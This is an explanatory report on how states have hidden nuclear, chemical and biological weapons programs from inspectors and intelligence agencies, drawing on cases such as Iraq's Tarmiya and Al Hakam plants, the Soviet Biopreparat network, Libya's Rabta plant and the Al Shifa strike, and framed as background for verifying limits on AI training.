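# How states hide weapons programs from inspectors and intelligence agencies, and what this means for verifying limits on AI

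## What states hide, and how inspectors and intelligence agencies look for it

Arms control agreements require states to give up certain weapons or to use dangerous technology only for civilian purposes, and verification means checking that they comply. Control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons depends on how hard they are to make and how easily outsiders can detect attempts to make them, according to *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress. States that wanted such weapons anyway have spent heavily to hide them. An international limit on training AI models would raise the same problem, since a government could accept the limit and secretly break it.

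Much of what outsiders know about how states hide weapons programs comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and inspectors then spent years working out what it had and how it had hidden it. Tucker (1996), who had served as an inspector there, described the Iraqi methods one by one in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*. Iraq was an extreme case, because oil money let it try every route to a bomb at once and pay a premium for goods that exporters could not legally sell it. Tucker thought few other states could afford as much, but he expected inspectors elsewhere to meet the same methods on a smaller scale.

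### Denial and deception

Denial means keeping an observer from seeing an activity, by secrecy, camouflage or control of emissions. Deception means giving the observer a false picture, for example by a cover story, a decoy or a forged record. Concealment is the general word for both. (The Soviet and Russian doctrine of maskirovka draws no sharp line between them.)

States nearly always use denial and deception together. Godson and Wirtz (2000), in *Strategic Denial and Deception*, define them separately but treat them as one activity, because a deceiver has to keep accurate information from the target while supplying false information. John Yurechko, an analyst at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, likewise said in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Briefing on Iraqi Denial and Deception* (2002) that nobody can lie convincingly about something while the truth is visible.

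Iraq used both denial, which hides evidence, and deception, which creates a false impression, to conceal the purpose of its uranium enrichment plant at Tarmiya. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that makes a bomb possible, and the plant did this with giant electromagnets, called calutrons, that needed a great deal of electricity. Satellites could photograph the building, but Iraqi engineers hid the evidence that would have explained it. Power arrived through an underground cable from a 150-megawatt substation several kilometres away, and the plant filtered its effluents three times so that no trace of radioactive material would escape. The engineers also used deception by leaving out a security fence, which the plant didn't need because it stood inside a large military zone. Western photo-interpreters saw an unfenced building with no visible power supply and took it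 for something unimportant. When inspectors came in 1991, Iraqi officials told them that Tarmiya was a testing facility for high-voltage transformers. That story depended on the filters, because enriched uranium in the air outside could have exposed it as false.

Godson and Wirtz write that good deception requires an overall plan for how the target should behave, an understanding of what the target will find plausible, channels to carry the false information, and a way to learn whether the target believed it. Iraq did well on the last of these. Its officials kept estimating how much the inspectors knew and tailored their statements to match. Tucker writes that Iraq's official accounts came to resemble Western intelligence assessments as a result. The inspectors were being told what they already knew, and they eventually stopped revealing all of it.

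### Signatures

A signature is an observable trace that an activity tends to leave, such as heat, power use, a building layout or particles. The Office of Technology Assessment described the signatures of each step a state takes to acquire chemical weapons. Because each step has its own signatures, a program that hides one step well may still be detected at another.

Some signatures of a weapons program are visible from orbit, while others can be detected only up close. In environmental sampling, nuclear inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the isotopes in single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The IAEA (2022), in its glossary of inspection terms, explains that the first results from a site become a baseline for later ones; if the particles do not fit the work the state has declared there, the agency raises the matter with the state. Equipment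 can also be a signature. At a factory that Iraq said made pesticide, UN inspectors found a dryer that could make powder too fine to settle on crops but the right size to stay in the air and reach the lungs.

A signature helps only analysts who know to look for it. Western photo-interpreters looked for enrichment plants built like American or Soviet ones, but Iraq had chosen a technique from the 1940s that few of them knew. US analysts had pictures of large saucer-shaped objects but could not identify them until June 1991, when a human source helped them work out that these were Iraq's calutrons.

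### The stages of a secret program

A weapons program usually begins with buying. Foreign suppliers and customs officers may ask what the goods are for, so states disguise their purchases. Iraq ordered through shell companies and roundabout shipping routes, split the parts of one factory among several suppliers, and bought some parts unfinished. A European foundry supplied the 4.5-metre-wide magnets for its calutrons as crude castings, and an Iraqi factory did the precise work that would have shown their purpose. Iraq also used harmless names in its paperwork, calling the nuclear weapons program "Petrochemical Project 3".

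Construction is harder to hide, because a building site is visible from above for months. A state can use civilian cover, for example by making a biological weapons plant look like a vaccine plant. It can also build underground or inside an existing building, or spread the work across many sites so that finding one does not end the program.

Once a plant is operating, its emissions and traffic can give it away, so operators filter exhaust and move important equipment at night. States can also hide chemical and biological weapons work behind civilian production, because much of the equipment is dual-use, meaning it can serve either purpose. Rolf Ekeus, who led the UN inspections in Iraq, warned that a production line could make chemical agents for a month or two, or even less, and then return to permitted work.

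A state under inspection must also declare what it has, and it can hide things by making a false or incomplete declaration. Tucker describes a pattern of "cheat and retreat" in which Iraq, when inspectors proved it had left something out, made another partial admission and presented that as the full truth.

Once inspectors arrive, the state can delay them at the gate, find out in advance where they are going, move material ahead of them, or clean the site by removing equipment, records and traces before they enter. Iraq built an organization to do these things.

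Finally, states can hide what they did in the past. Even a state that has really disarmed has to show what became of its old stocks. A state with something to hide can claim that it destroyed them without witnesses or that the records burned, but a state that disarmed and kept bad records may have to give the same explanation.

### The inspecting bodies

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Under its standard agreement, a state must declare that material, keep accounts of it and admit inspectors. On routine visits, inspectors may go only to points agreed in advance. The Additional Protocol, a later supplement, gives the agency wider access in states that accept it.

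The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programs from 1991 to 1998, while the IAEA led the nuclear inspections. UNSCOM could enter any site without notice, and Iraq had no right to refuse. UNSCOM could also take documents and samples, interview staff, install cameras and fly over the country.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. Members must declare their stocks, their weapons plants and certain civilian chemical plants, and admit inspectors to them. They must also accept a challenge inspection elsewhere on their territory if another member requests one.

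The Security Council imposed UNSCOM's powers on Iraq after it lost the Gulf War, and backed them with the threat of force. Tucker considered these powers far more intrusive than anything a state would accept in a negotiation. Results from Iraq are therefore better evidence of what inspectors can do at their strongest than of what an ordinary treaty will achieve.

### What the searchers work with

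Inspection normally starts from a declaration, a state's formal account of its sites, materials and past work. Even a false declaration is useful. UNSCOM sent Iraq's declarations to about 60 UN member states, some of which replied with intelligence on suspect sites that Iraq had omitted. Inspectors also looked for gaps in the declarations. Iraq said early on that only ten scientists had worked on biological warfare. UNSCOM noticed that the program seemed to have top officials and technical staff but no middle managers, and eventually counted more than 150 scientists and senior technicians.

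A material balance compares what a state acquired with what it used, destroyed or still holds. For nuclear material the IAEA writes it as

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the stock at the start of a period, X what came in, Y what went out, and PE the stock that the operator measures at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for", the gap that needs explaining. UNSCOM did a similar sum for the nutrients on which laboratories grow bacteria. Western suppliers' figures showed that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons in 1988 alone, and UNSCOM could account for 22. The remaining 17 tons were far more than hospitals could have needed, at under 200 kilograms a year for the whole country.

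Inspectors can check declared stocks by measuring a random sample. Suppose a store holds N containers and a state would have to empty D of them to get the amount it wants. To keep the chance of missing the theft down to β, inspectors measure about n = N(1 − β^(1/D)) containers. With 100 containers, 5 of them empty, and a 10 percent chance of a miss, they measure 37. The formula assumes that inspectors can recognise an empty container. It also covers only containers on the list, so sampling declared goods will not reveal an undeclared factory.

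Finding such a factory takes other tools, such as the no-notice inspection, in which the state does not learn the target until the team arrives or is about to. UNSCOM teams studied a site map drawn from aerial photographs, took a roundabout route to keep their Iraqi escorts from guessing the destination, told the workers to stay until the search was over, and had helicopters watch the perimeter. A shorter warning gives the state less time to clean the site, so evidence is more likely to remain. The IAEA can also arrive unannounced, but only for a portion of its routine inspections. To go beyond the agreed places, it needs a special inspection, and it normally has to consult the state and get its agreement first.

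Inspectors still need to know where to go, and states can help them through what diplomats call national technical means, chiefly satellites and the interception of signals. But Cordesman (2003) warned in *Iraq and Weapons of Mass Destruction* that governments capable of building such weapons also tend to understand when satellites pass over and how other countries track their imports. Secrecy also limits what agencies will share. UNSCOM's leaders could look at American satellite photographs, but its analysts could not keep them. The United States got round this by lending UNSCOM a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, whose film the analysts did keep. Satellite images can also mislead. In July 1991 satellites found what seemed to be undeclared Scud missiles at an Iraqi base, and a team set out within 48 hours, but the missiles were decoys.

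Procurement records and people can provide information that cameras cannot. A state does not control the invoices of the foreign companies it buys from, which is why the supplier figures on bacterial nutrients did so much damage to Iraq's account. Inspectors interviewed Iraqi scientists repeatedly over several years, pressing them on contradictions between their statements and outside evidence. Defectors can reveal more at once. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Shortly afterwards, Iraq handed over some 40 tons of documents and other material, apparently to reduce the value of whatever he might reveal. By then UNSCOM had also begun to investigate how Iraq organized its concealment, a change of method that the Washington Institute, an American research organization, dates to 1995.

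### Misses and false alarms

Searchers can miss a real program, or raise a false alarm by reporting one that does not exist. With the same evidence, they can usually reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa.

The trade-off between false alarms and missed thefts can be calculated for a material balance. At plants that separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, the IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1 percent. If a plant handles 1,000 kilograms between two stocktakings, the standard deviation of the balance is 10 kilograms, and an honest operator's books will often be off by that much. If inspectors raise an alarm at any gap of more than 20 kilograms in either direction, and errors are normally distributed, they will raise a false alarm about once in 22 balances and miss a theft of 20 kilograms half the time. Raising the threshold to 30 kilograms cuts false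 alarms to about one in 370, but inspectors will then miss the same theft five times out of six. The IAEA generally sets the false-alarm probability low, at around 1 percent, to limit the number of discrepancies it has to investigate. Reducing both kinds of error together requires better measurements.

Nobody can attach numbers like these to a judgment about a whole country, and politics also affects such judgments. A miss can occur even when people suspect a violation. The Allied commission that inspected Germany from 1920 to 1926 knew of violations of the Treaty of Versailles but found no convincing proof that they were systematic, and the Allies accepted Germany's innocent explanations. Godson and Wirtz relate that, as the work ended, a British naval inspector told his German counterpart, "Not one word you uttered was true," and thanked him for giving answers clever enough to let the inspector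 believe them.

The best-known false alarm came in 2002, when the CIA wrote in *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002) that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Early the next year Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, presented intercepted conversations and satellite images that he said showed Iraq cleaning up sites before inspectors came, according to *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*, from Britain's official inquiry into the war. After the invasion David Kay, the former chief US weapons inspector, said that searchers were unlikely to find large stockpiles, according to the U.S. Institute of Peace's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*. A mistaken belief that a state is hiding weapons is hard to correct by searching, because inspectors would also find nothing if the weapons were well hidden.

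### Judging how well a technique worked

For any technique, it is useful to ask how long it worked, what ended it, and whether inspectors, intelligence, insiders or luck exposed it. The answers are often mixed. Tarmiya's disguise held until after the 1991 war, when Iraq's defeat let inspectors into the country. Inspectors, satellites and a human source all helped identify the calutrons. Iraq's wider concealment kept inspectors and foreign agencies from measuring the full extent of its programs for more than four years after that, even though UNSCOM was already working inside the country.

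These measures probably overstate how well searchers do, since they cover only techniques that somebody eventually discovered. Yurechko quoted a well-known saying in the field, "We have never found anything that our enemies have successfully concealed." The saying is a fair caution about the historical record. But he used it in October 2002 to ask how many undetected biological weapons plants Iraq had, and it was not evidence either way on that question.

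## Weapons work under civilian cover

A state that puts weapons work inside a civilian institution can leave the building in the open, as long as outsiders accept a false account of what happens there. Biological weapons plants are especially hard to find because most of what they contain could also be used in a vaccine factory.

### How civilian cover works

A civilian institution gives a weapons program a legal reason to hire specialists and buy equipment. Iraq's nuclear program employed more than 20,000 people, 7,000 of them scientists and engineers, and much of what it bought abroad was dual-use equipment that suppliers could sell legally. Iraq's large petrochemical industry made these purchases look ordinary, according to *Deception Activities*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists. The war with Iran also gave Iraq a plausible need to replace worn-out industrial goods,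 and Western governments that favoured Iraq in the war let through exports that might otherwise have worried them.

A state using civilian cover also needs an explanation for anything that looks odd. Tucker relates that when inspectors first saw Iraq's calutron magnets, officials told them these were mass spectrometers. The lie was close to the truth, because a mass spectrometer is a laboratory instrument that also uses magnets to sort atoms by weight. But such stories commit the state to details that a specialist can check. A factory that supposedly makes pesticide, for example, should have suitable equipment and customers for its product.

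### Telling military use from civilian use

The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) asked in *Dual Use Deception* why states agree to limit some technologies but not others. Nearly every military technology has some civilian use, so calling a technology dual-use explains little. They instead describe each technology by two variables they call distinguishability and integration.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends partly on physical differences. A warship doesn't look like a cargo ship, but microbes look much the same whatever their intended use. It also depends on whether military and civilian developers use the same equipment and whether they deploy the results in different places. The speed at which a civilian plant can switch to military work matters too, because a slow conversion gives observers longer to notice.

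Integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, determines what else an inspector will see. Inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces, but inspecting a drone factory may reveal information about other military drones, as well as commercial secrets.

If a technology is hard to distinguish, outsiders need intrusive inspections to check it. If it is also highly integrated, those inspections expose so much else that states refuse them. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". They scored 24 technologies, some of them separately for different periods, and four of their results bear on civilian cover:

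| Technology | Distinguishability | Military integration | Civilian integration | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets, from 1970 | High | Low | Low | Limits, with a mix of verification measures |
| Nuclear, from 1945 | Low | Low | Low | Limits, with intrusive inspections |
| Chemical, from 1850 | Low | Low | High | A ban, with intrusive inspections |
| Biological, from 1953 | Low | Low | High | A ban, without verification |

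Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In the 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space program and its missiles, so the United States wanted to inspect both before it would agree to a missile freeze. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. American analysts could now tell them apart from a distance, so the United States stopped demanding inspections. Vaynman and Volpe credit the change in the rockets more than any improvement in satellites.

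Chemical and biological technology also have the same scores in the table, but only the chemical ban has inspectors, so the theory's scores alone can't explain the difference. Politics probably explains some of it. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), talks on verifying the biological ban failed amid disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. Daley still thinks the technology made these disputes harder to settle, since the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. He sees a similar difficulty in data centers that train AI models.

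The theory is about agreements, but it also implies that civilian cover for cheating should work best where military work is hard to tell apart from civilian work. Biological weapons are the clearest test of this.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile*. The convention allows work on dangerous microbes for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" and forbids it for weapons. It did not create an inspectorate. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially belonged to the civilian microbiological industry. Military officers held senior posts in it, and the Ministry of Defence was its most important customer.

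Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head before he emigrated to the United States in 1992, said it had more than 30,000 employees. Russia has never published records that would confirm this figure. The figure is also a poor guide to how many people worked on weapons, because Biopreparat did make vaccines and other medical products, and many employees worked only on those.

Soviet officials called their cover stories "legends", and Biopreparat had more than one. It told outsiders and junior employees that its institutes developed medicines, vaccines and pesticides. It told scientists with a security clearance that some of the work was secret because it would protect the country against foreign biological attack. Only people with a higher clearance learned that the purpose was to make weapons.

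The defence story was probably the more useful of the two. It explained the guards and the dangerous microbes, which employees could see, and it described work that the convention permits. Scientists who believed it could also repeat it to foreign colleagues without lying.

Biopreparat fits Vaynman and Volpe's account of low distinguishability well. Its weapons scientists used much the same equipment as vaccine makers, and some of its factories made civilian products in peacetime but stood ready to switch to weapons in a war. Civilian cover hid the network's purpose from Western governments until 1989, but they suspected much earlier that the Soviet Union was violating the convention. The United States formally accused it of doing so in January 1984, according to the US State Department's *2025 Arms Control Treaty Compliance Report* (2025).

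### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

One reason for that suspicion was an anthrax outbreak in April 1979 in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died. The anthrax came from a Ministry of Defence laboratory, which was separate from Biopreparat, and the government needed an innocent explanation for the deaths.

Soviet officials said that people had eaten meat from infected animals. The story was plausible because livestock naturally get anthrax and people can catch it from their meat. Local authorities acted as if it were true, warning residents about meat from private sellers. The KGB, the Soviet security service, took away hospital records. In 1988 Soviet doctors travelled to the United States to present the meat explanation to American scientists. Some of them found it credible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the US government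 on biological weapons.

Meselson took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993, once Russia had opened it to foreigners. His study with colleagues, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), compared the patterns each explanation predicted: bad meat would have caused illness wherever people bought and ate it, while anthrax released into the air would have struck people who were downwind at the time. The team interviewed survivors and victims' families, took dates from gravestones, and worked out where each patient had probably been during the day in early April.

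Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Farther south, livestock had died of anthrax along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction shortly before people began to fall ill. Meat sales could hardly have produced this pattern, and the team concluded that the laboratory had released anthrax into the air.

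Medical evidence supported the same conclusion. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue from the victims despite the KGB's seizure of records. They and an American colleague reported in 1993 that the damage matched inhaled anthrax. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had said in 1992 that the military was responsible. The meat explanation had remained official for thirteen years. Foreign experts couldn't test it properly until they could enter the city, talk to families and examine the tissue.

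### A defector, and then visits

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 during a trip to France. He told British intelligence what the network was for and that it was far larger than Western agencies had thought. Britain and the United States raised the matter privately with Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 he let a joint team visit four Biopreparat sites.

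The visitors saw equipment for testing how microbes spread through the air, on a scale they thought excessive for medical research. Their hosts then claimed the work was for defence. The visitors could not easily disprove this by looking, because a country defending itself against airborne germs also has to test how they spread. At Vector, an institute in Siberia, an employee told David Kelly, a British microbiologist on the team, that scientists there were working with smallpox. The Soviet Union had told the World Health Organization that it kept the virus only at an institute in Moscow. The team left convinced that the program was offensive, but it had known from Pasechnik where to go and what to ask.

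Yeltsin confirmed in April 1992 that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons program. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to exchange visits, and in 1993 and 1994 American and British experts went to several more civilian sites in Russia. Russian experts visited pharmaceutical plants in the United States and Britain in return. The three governments then failed to agree on rules for visiting military sites, and the visits stopped. Western experts never got into the Russian Ministry of Defence's biological laboratories.

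Vaynman and Volpe's idea of integration explains only part of this failure. Drug companies worried about showing their plants to foreigners, as the theory predicts for an industry with so many civilian uses. But the talks broke down over military laboratories. Vaynman and Volpe rate biological weapons as a niche activity within armed forces, which should make inspections there less damaging. Russia may have had other military secrets at those sites, or it may have been hiding a weapons program, and its refusal alone isn't enough to tell which.

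### What the United States alleges about Russia now

The US government says the program never ended. Its April 2021 compliance report was the first to state outright that Russia maintained an offensive program, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. The 2025 report repeats the finding and adds that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet program.

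Members of the convention have promised to send each other annual reports on their past weapons programs and their defensive research. In its reports, Russia has consistently said that there is "nothing new to declare" about biodefence and has never mentioned any Ministry of Defence site, as the US State Department complains. Russia has also made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet program. The department points to costly renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, where Soviet scientists once studied viruses as weapons. The renovations continued in 2024.

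These facts show that Russia is secretive and has kept the means to make biological weapons, but not that it is making them. The department writes that the renovated buildings "could support" an offensive program, and they could presumably support a defensive one too. Its finding may rest on classified intelligence, but an outside reader can't check that.

Another accusation followed in early 2026, when a European assessment concluded that Russia had used epibatidine, a poison found in the skin of a South American frog, on the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who had died in an Arctic prison two years earlier. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said that Washington had no reason to dispute this, according to FDD (2026), a policy brief from the advocacy institute Foundation for Defense of Democracies. If the assessment is right, it is evidence that Russia keeps and uses poisons, but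 much weaker evidence of a large program, because killing one person takes very little poison. The following month DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, told a Senate committee that the department was trying to strengthen enforcement of the ban on biological weapons and wanted an AI system to help verify it.

Russia has made similar accusations against the United States since 2022, saying that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine worked on biological weapons. Ukraine denies this. Tulsi Gabbard, the departing US director of national intelligence, revived the claim in June 2026 by publishing material about some 40 US laboratories there that had studied pathogens, according to Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий* ("Russia received no answers from the US and Ukraine on biolabs").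 Studying pathogens is lawful, and hospitals and veterinary services depend on it. The UN said in March 2022 that it had no information that either country had broken the convention. But the convention has no standing inspectors who could have visited the laboratories to check the claim.

### Rabta

Libya tried the same kind of cover for chemical weapons. In the 1980s it built a plant at Rabta, southwest of Tripoli, and said it would produce pharmaceuticals. The main foreign supplier was Imhausen-Chemie, a West German company. To get the equipment past German export officials, the company pretended it was building a drug factory in Hong Kong, which hid the real destination and gave the purchases an innocent purpose.

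The cover failed before the plant was fully running. In 1988 the United States publicly accused Libya of preparing to make chemical weapons there. Satellite photographs showed a large plant in a remote valley, with defences a drug company wouldn't normally need, and American intelligence had reportedly intercepted Libyan calls asking the German supplier for technical help. The West German government at first said it had no proof against Imhausen-Chemie. It later opened a criminal case, and in 1990 a court sent the company's head to prison.

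Vaynman and Volpe score a technology's integration across the whole world, and by that standard chemical technology is everywhere. The Rabta case suggests that cover depends instead on the economy of the country doing the hiding. Iraq could hide its nuclear purchases among those of a real petrochemical industry. Libya had little pharmaceutical industry, so a huge drug plant in the desert stood out, and Libya had to rely on foreigners who could talk or whose records a court could seize.

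In March 1990 Libya announced that fire had destroyed the plant. The US government at first believed the damage was serious, but a French commercial satellite photographed the site a few days later, and the main buildings were still standing. American officials came to think the Libyans had staged the fire, reportedly by burning tyres and painting scorch marks on the walls. Libya would have had a clear motive, since a government has no reason to bomb a plant it believes is already destroyed. The deception worked for weeks at most, because anyone with a later photograph could check it.

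Libya renounced its secret weapons programs in December 2003 and joined the Chemical Weapons Convention early the next year. It declared more than 20 tonnes of mustard agent, which blisters the skin and lungs, and over 3,000 empty bombs designed to carry chemical weapons. It also acknowledged that Rabta had been a weapons plant, which confirmed the accusation of 1988. American estimates of the quantity were less certain. The US Defense Department had said that Rabta made up to 100 tons of chemical agents before 1990. Libyan concealment may explain part of the difference, because after Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011 the new government found and declared more mustard agent that his government had kept back. The other members of the convention let Libya convert Rabta into a real pharmaceutical factory.

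### Al Hakam

Iraq's main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, had a better cover story, and UN inspectors walked through it without recognising its purpose. The plant was in the desert about 80 kilometres southwest of Baghdad. Iraqi officials said it made two commercial products, a pesticide based on insect-killing bacteria and a microbial protein to add to animal feed. Both are real products that need fermentation equipment, so the story explained most of what a visitor would see.

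The chicken feed story did not explain the plant's air defences, which a feed plant would not usually have. But Iraq had just fought two wars in which its enemies bombed industrial sites, so even the air defences were not conclusive evidence of weapons work.

Inspectors who came in 1991 looked for the safety features of a Western laboratory that handles deadly microbes, such as sealed rooms and filters for outgoing air. Al Hakam had very few of these, which seemed to support Iraq's story. The inspectors had assumed that Iraq would protect its workers and neighbours as carefully as a Western government would, but Iraq had accepted more risk, and the remote site reduced the danger to anyone outside.

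Western photo-interpreters had made a similar mistake about the missing fence at Tarmiya. A missing feature is useful evidence against a weapons program only if a weapons plant would need that feature. Sealed rooms make a biological weapons plant safer, but Iraq could operate without them, so their absence should have been treated as weak evidence.

The pesticide line gave inspectors better evidence. Iraq had described the product, so specialists could compare the line's dryer, which made powder too fine to settle on crops, with what that product required. Tucker writes that evidence at dual-use plants usually lies in such details, and that only people who know the production process well will notice them. UNSCOM therefore valued inspectors who had served on several missions, and it put different kinds of specialists on each team because one person's observation often made sense only alongside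 another's.

The dryer raised suspicion but did not prove what the plant was for. According to FAS, Iraq denied from 1991 until 1995 that it had ever had a biological weapons program, and during those years it kept equipment and a core group of technical staff together at Al Hakam. Civilian cover let Iraq preserve a weapons team in a working factory while inspectors were in the country. UNSCOM's questions about imported growth media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria, helped force Iraq to admit to the program in July 1995. Iraqi documents later confirmed the plant's purpose, and UNSCOM blew it up in June 1996.

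The case also changed how inspectors monitored civilian industry. UNSCOM did not know everything Iraq had done, and Iraq could easily convert civilian biological plants to weapons work, so the commission had to watch a wide range of laboratories and factories. Most of these sites were probably innocent, so civilian cover burdens honest businesses too. Inspectors can't exempt them without also exempting disguised weapons plants like Al Hakam.

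### Al Shifa

On 20 August 1998, two years after the demolition of Al Hakam, the United States fired cruise missiles at the Al Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan, which it believed was another weapons plant. It also fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan run by al-Qaeda, the jihadist group led by Osama bin Laden, which had bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania on 7 August.

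The main physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent working for the CIA had collected near the plant some months earlier. A laboratory found in it a chemical that American officials associated with the nerve agent VX. Officials also described financial links between bin Laden and the Sudanese military industry, which they connected to the factory. Some officials said at first that the plant did not seem to sell any medicines.

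That last claim was wrong. Al Shifa made medicines for people and animals, and it had a UN-approved contract to supply veterinary drugs to Iraq. Foreigners who had worked at the plant or visited it said they had seen nothing suspicious. A Sudanese businessman, Salah Idris, had bought the plant earlier that year, apparently without the US government knowing. Chemists hired by his lawyers took samples after the attack and found no trace of the chemical. The United States froze his bank accounts but released them in 1999 rather than defend the freeze in court.

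None of this proves the plant had no role in weapons work. A cover factory would also make real medicines, as Biopreparat did, and visitors to Al Hakam had missed its purpose. Soil taken after an explosion can also differ from soil taken before it. Senior Clinton administration officials kept defending the decision, citing the original sample. But the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the attacks of 2001, reported in 2004 that nobody had found independent evidence to support the CIA's assessment.

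The sample was weak evidence for other reasons. Outsiders had to trust one agent's word about where the sample came from, and critics argued that the laboratory might have confused the chemical with a similar pesticide compound. Even a correct result would have shown only that the chemical had been in the ground nearby. It could have passed through the area without anyone making it at Al Shifa.

A simple calculation shows why analysts should want more than one sign of this kind. Suppose that 1 in 50 drug factories is really a weapons plant, and that a warning sign appears at 90 percent of weapons plants and 10 percent of legitimate factories. Among 5,000 factories, the sign will appear at 90 of the 100 weapons plants and 490 of the 4,900 legitimate factories, so a factory with the sign has only about a 16 percent chance of being a weapons plant. If a second sign is equally reliable and occurs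 independently of the first in both groups, a factory with both signs has about a 62 percent chance.

The numbers are invented, and real warning signs are seldom independent. A factory that handles pesticides, for instance, might produce both a suspicious soil sample and a suspicious list of imports for the same innocent reason. At Al Hakam, inspectors could compare evidence from separate sources: the dryer, the import figures and, later, Iraq's own documents. The United States had much less evidence to combine at Al Shifa, and it sent no one to inspect the plant openly before attacking it. Sudan afterwards asked the UN Security Council to send investigators, but the United States opposed the request and the council never sent a team.

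## Dispersed, mobile and underground sites

A state can disguise a visible weapons building as a civilian one. It can also hide weapons work by spreading it over many sites, putting it on trucks or burying it. Each of these methods weakens some signatures and creates others.

### Dispersal

On the eve of the 1991 Gulf War, American air planners had only two Iraqi nuclear targets on their list, a uranium mine and the research complex at Al Tuwaitha. The list grew to eight during the war, and by the end the Defense Intelligence Agency counted five of these targets as destroyed and two as damaged. By October 1991 UN inspection teams had uncovered 21 nuclear facilities, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993). Pilots had hit one of them, a duplicate of the Tarmiya plant built at Ash Sharqat, believing it was a missile site. The bombing had looked nearly complete because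 analysts measured it against a list that left out more than half the sites.

Dispersal protects a program from bombs better than from inspectors. Suppose outsiders have a 5 percent chance of discovering any given site, independently of the others. If the state splits the program equally among 20 sites instead of keeping it in one, the chance that they find at least one site rises from 5 percent to about 64 percent (1 − 0.95^20). Each discovery exposes only a twentieth of the work, which helps greatly if the state fears an air raid, but a single illegal site is enough to prove that the state broke an agreement.

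One discovery also tends to lead to others, because dispersed sites need people, trucks and messages to connect them, and a delivery record at one site may identify the next. Before the Gulf War, Iraq moved much of its missile force out of its main bases, probably by the end of August 1990. American analysts saw vehicles disappearing from those bases, but only a few at a time, and reported most cases as isolated changes. They did not understand how large the dispersal was, and they could not find where the vehicles had gone.

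### The hunt for Iraq's Scud launchers

Those vehicles included the launchers for Iraq's Scuds, Soviet-designed missiles that Iraqi engineers had modified to fly farther. During the war Iraq fired about 88 of them, mainly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Planners in the US-led coalition had expected the first launches to come from fixed sites in western Iraq. They had also expected mobile crews to spend several hours setting up, as Soviet crews did in exercises, and to reveal their positions in the process.

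Iraq never used the fixed sites, but they drew the opening air strikes away from the trucks. The mobile crews cut their set-up times and mostly avoided sending radio or radar signals before firing. They also placed decoys around the launch areas, some so realistic that UN inspectors later could not tell them from real launchers by eye at more than 25 yards.

*Scud War, Round Two*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, counts 2,493 coalition sorties against Scud targets. The U.S. Air Force survey counts only about 1,460 strikes because it leaves out support aircraft and patrols that found no Scuds and bombed something else. Only about 215 of those strikes were reported attacks on mobile launchers. Most of the others hit factories, fixed sites, and the culverts and bridges where a launcher might be hiding. Aircrews claimed to have destroyed around 80 launchers. The survey team found no indisputable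 proof that aircraft operating on their own had destroyed even one, though it thought the coalition might have destroyed a handful.

Whether aircraft could catch a mobile launcher depended on how soon they arrived after a sighting. Pilots could see a launch from far away at night, but the crew could leave within minutes. A truck that drives at speed v for a time t can be anywhere in a circle of area π(vt)². At 50 kilometres an hour, the circle covers about 220 square kilometres after ten minutes and four times as much after twenty. If the truck keeps to a single road, the search narrows to a 17-kilometre stretch after ten minutes, but the pilot still has to recognise it among the other traffic.

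Even a very fast response might not have been enough. The survey team concluded that F-15E crews generally couldn't find a launcher even when told which square mile it had fired from, and a truck at 50 kilometres an hour can leave a circle of that size in just over a minute. In a trial in late 1990, American crews had precise coordinates for a real Scud launcher, but it was still "virtually impossible to find" at night. During the war, patrolling aircraft saw 42 launches. The National Interest's *The First Gulf War Shows How Hard It Is* reports that crews who saw a launch at night were able to target the launcher less than 20 percent of the time.

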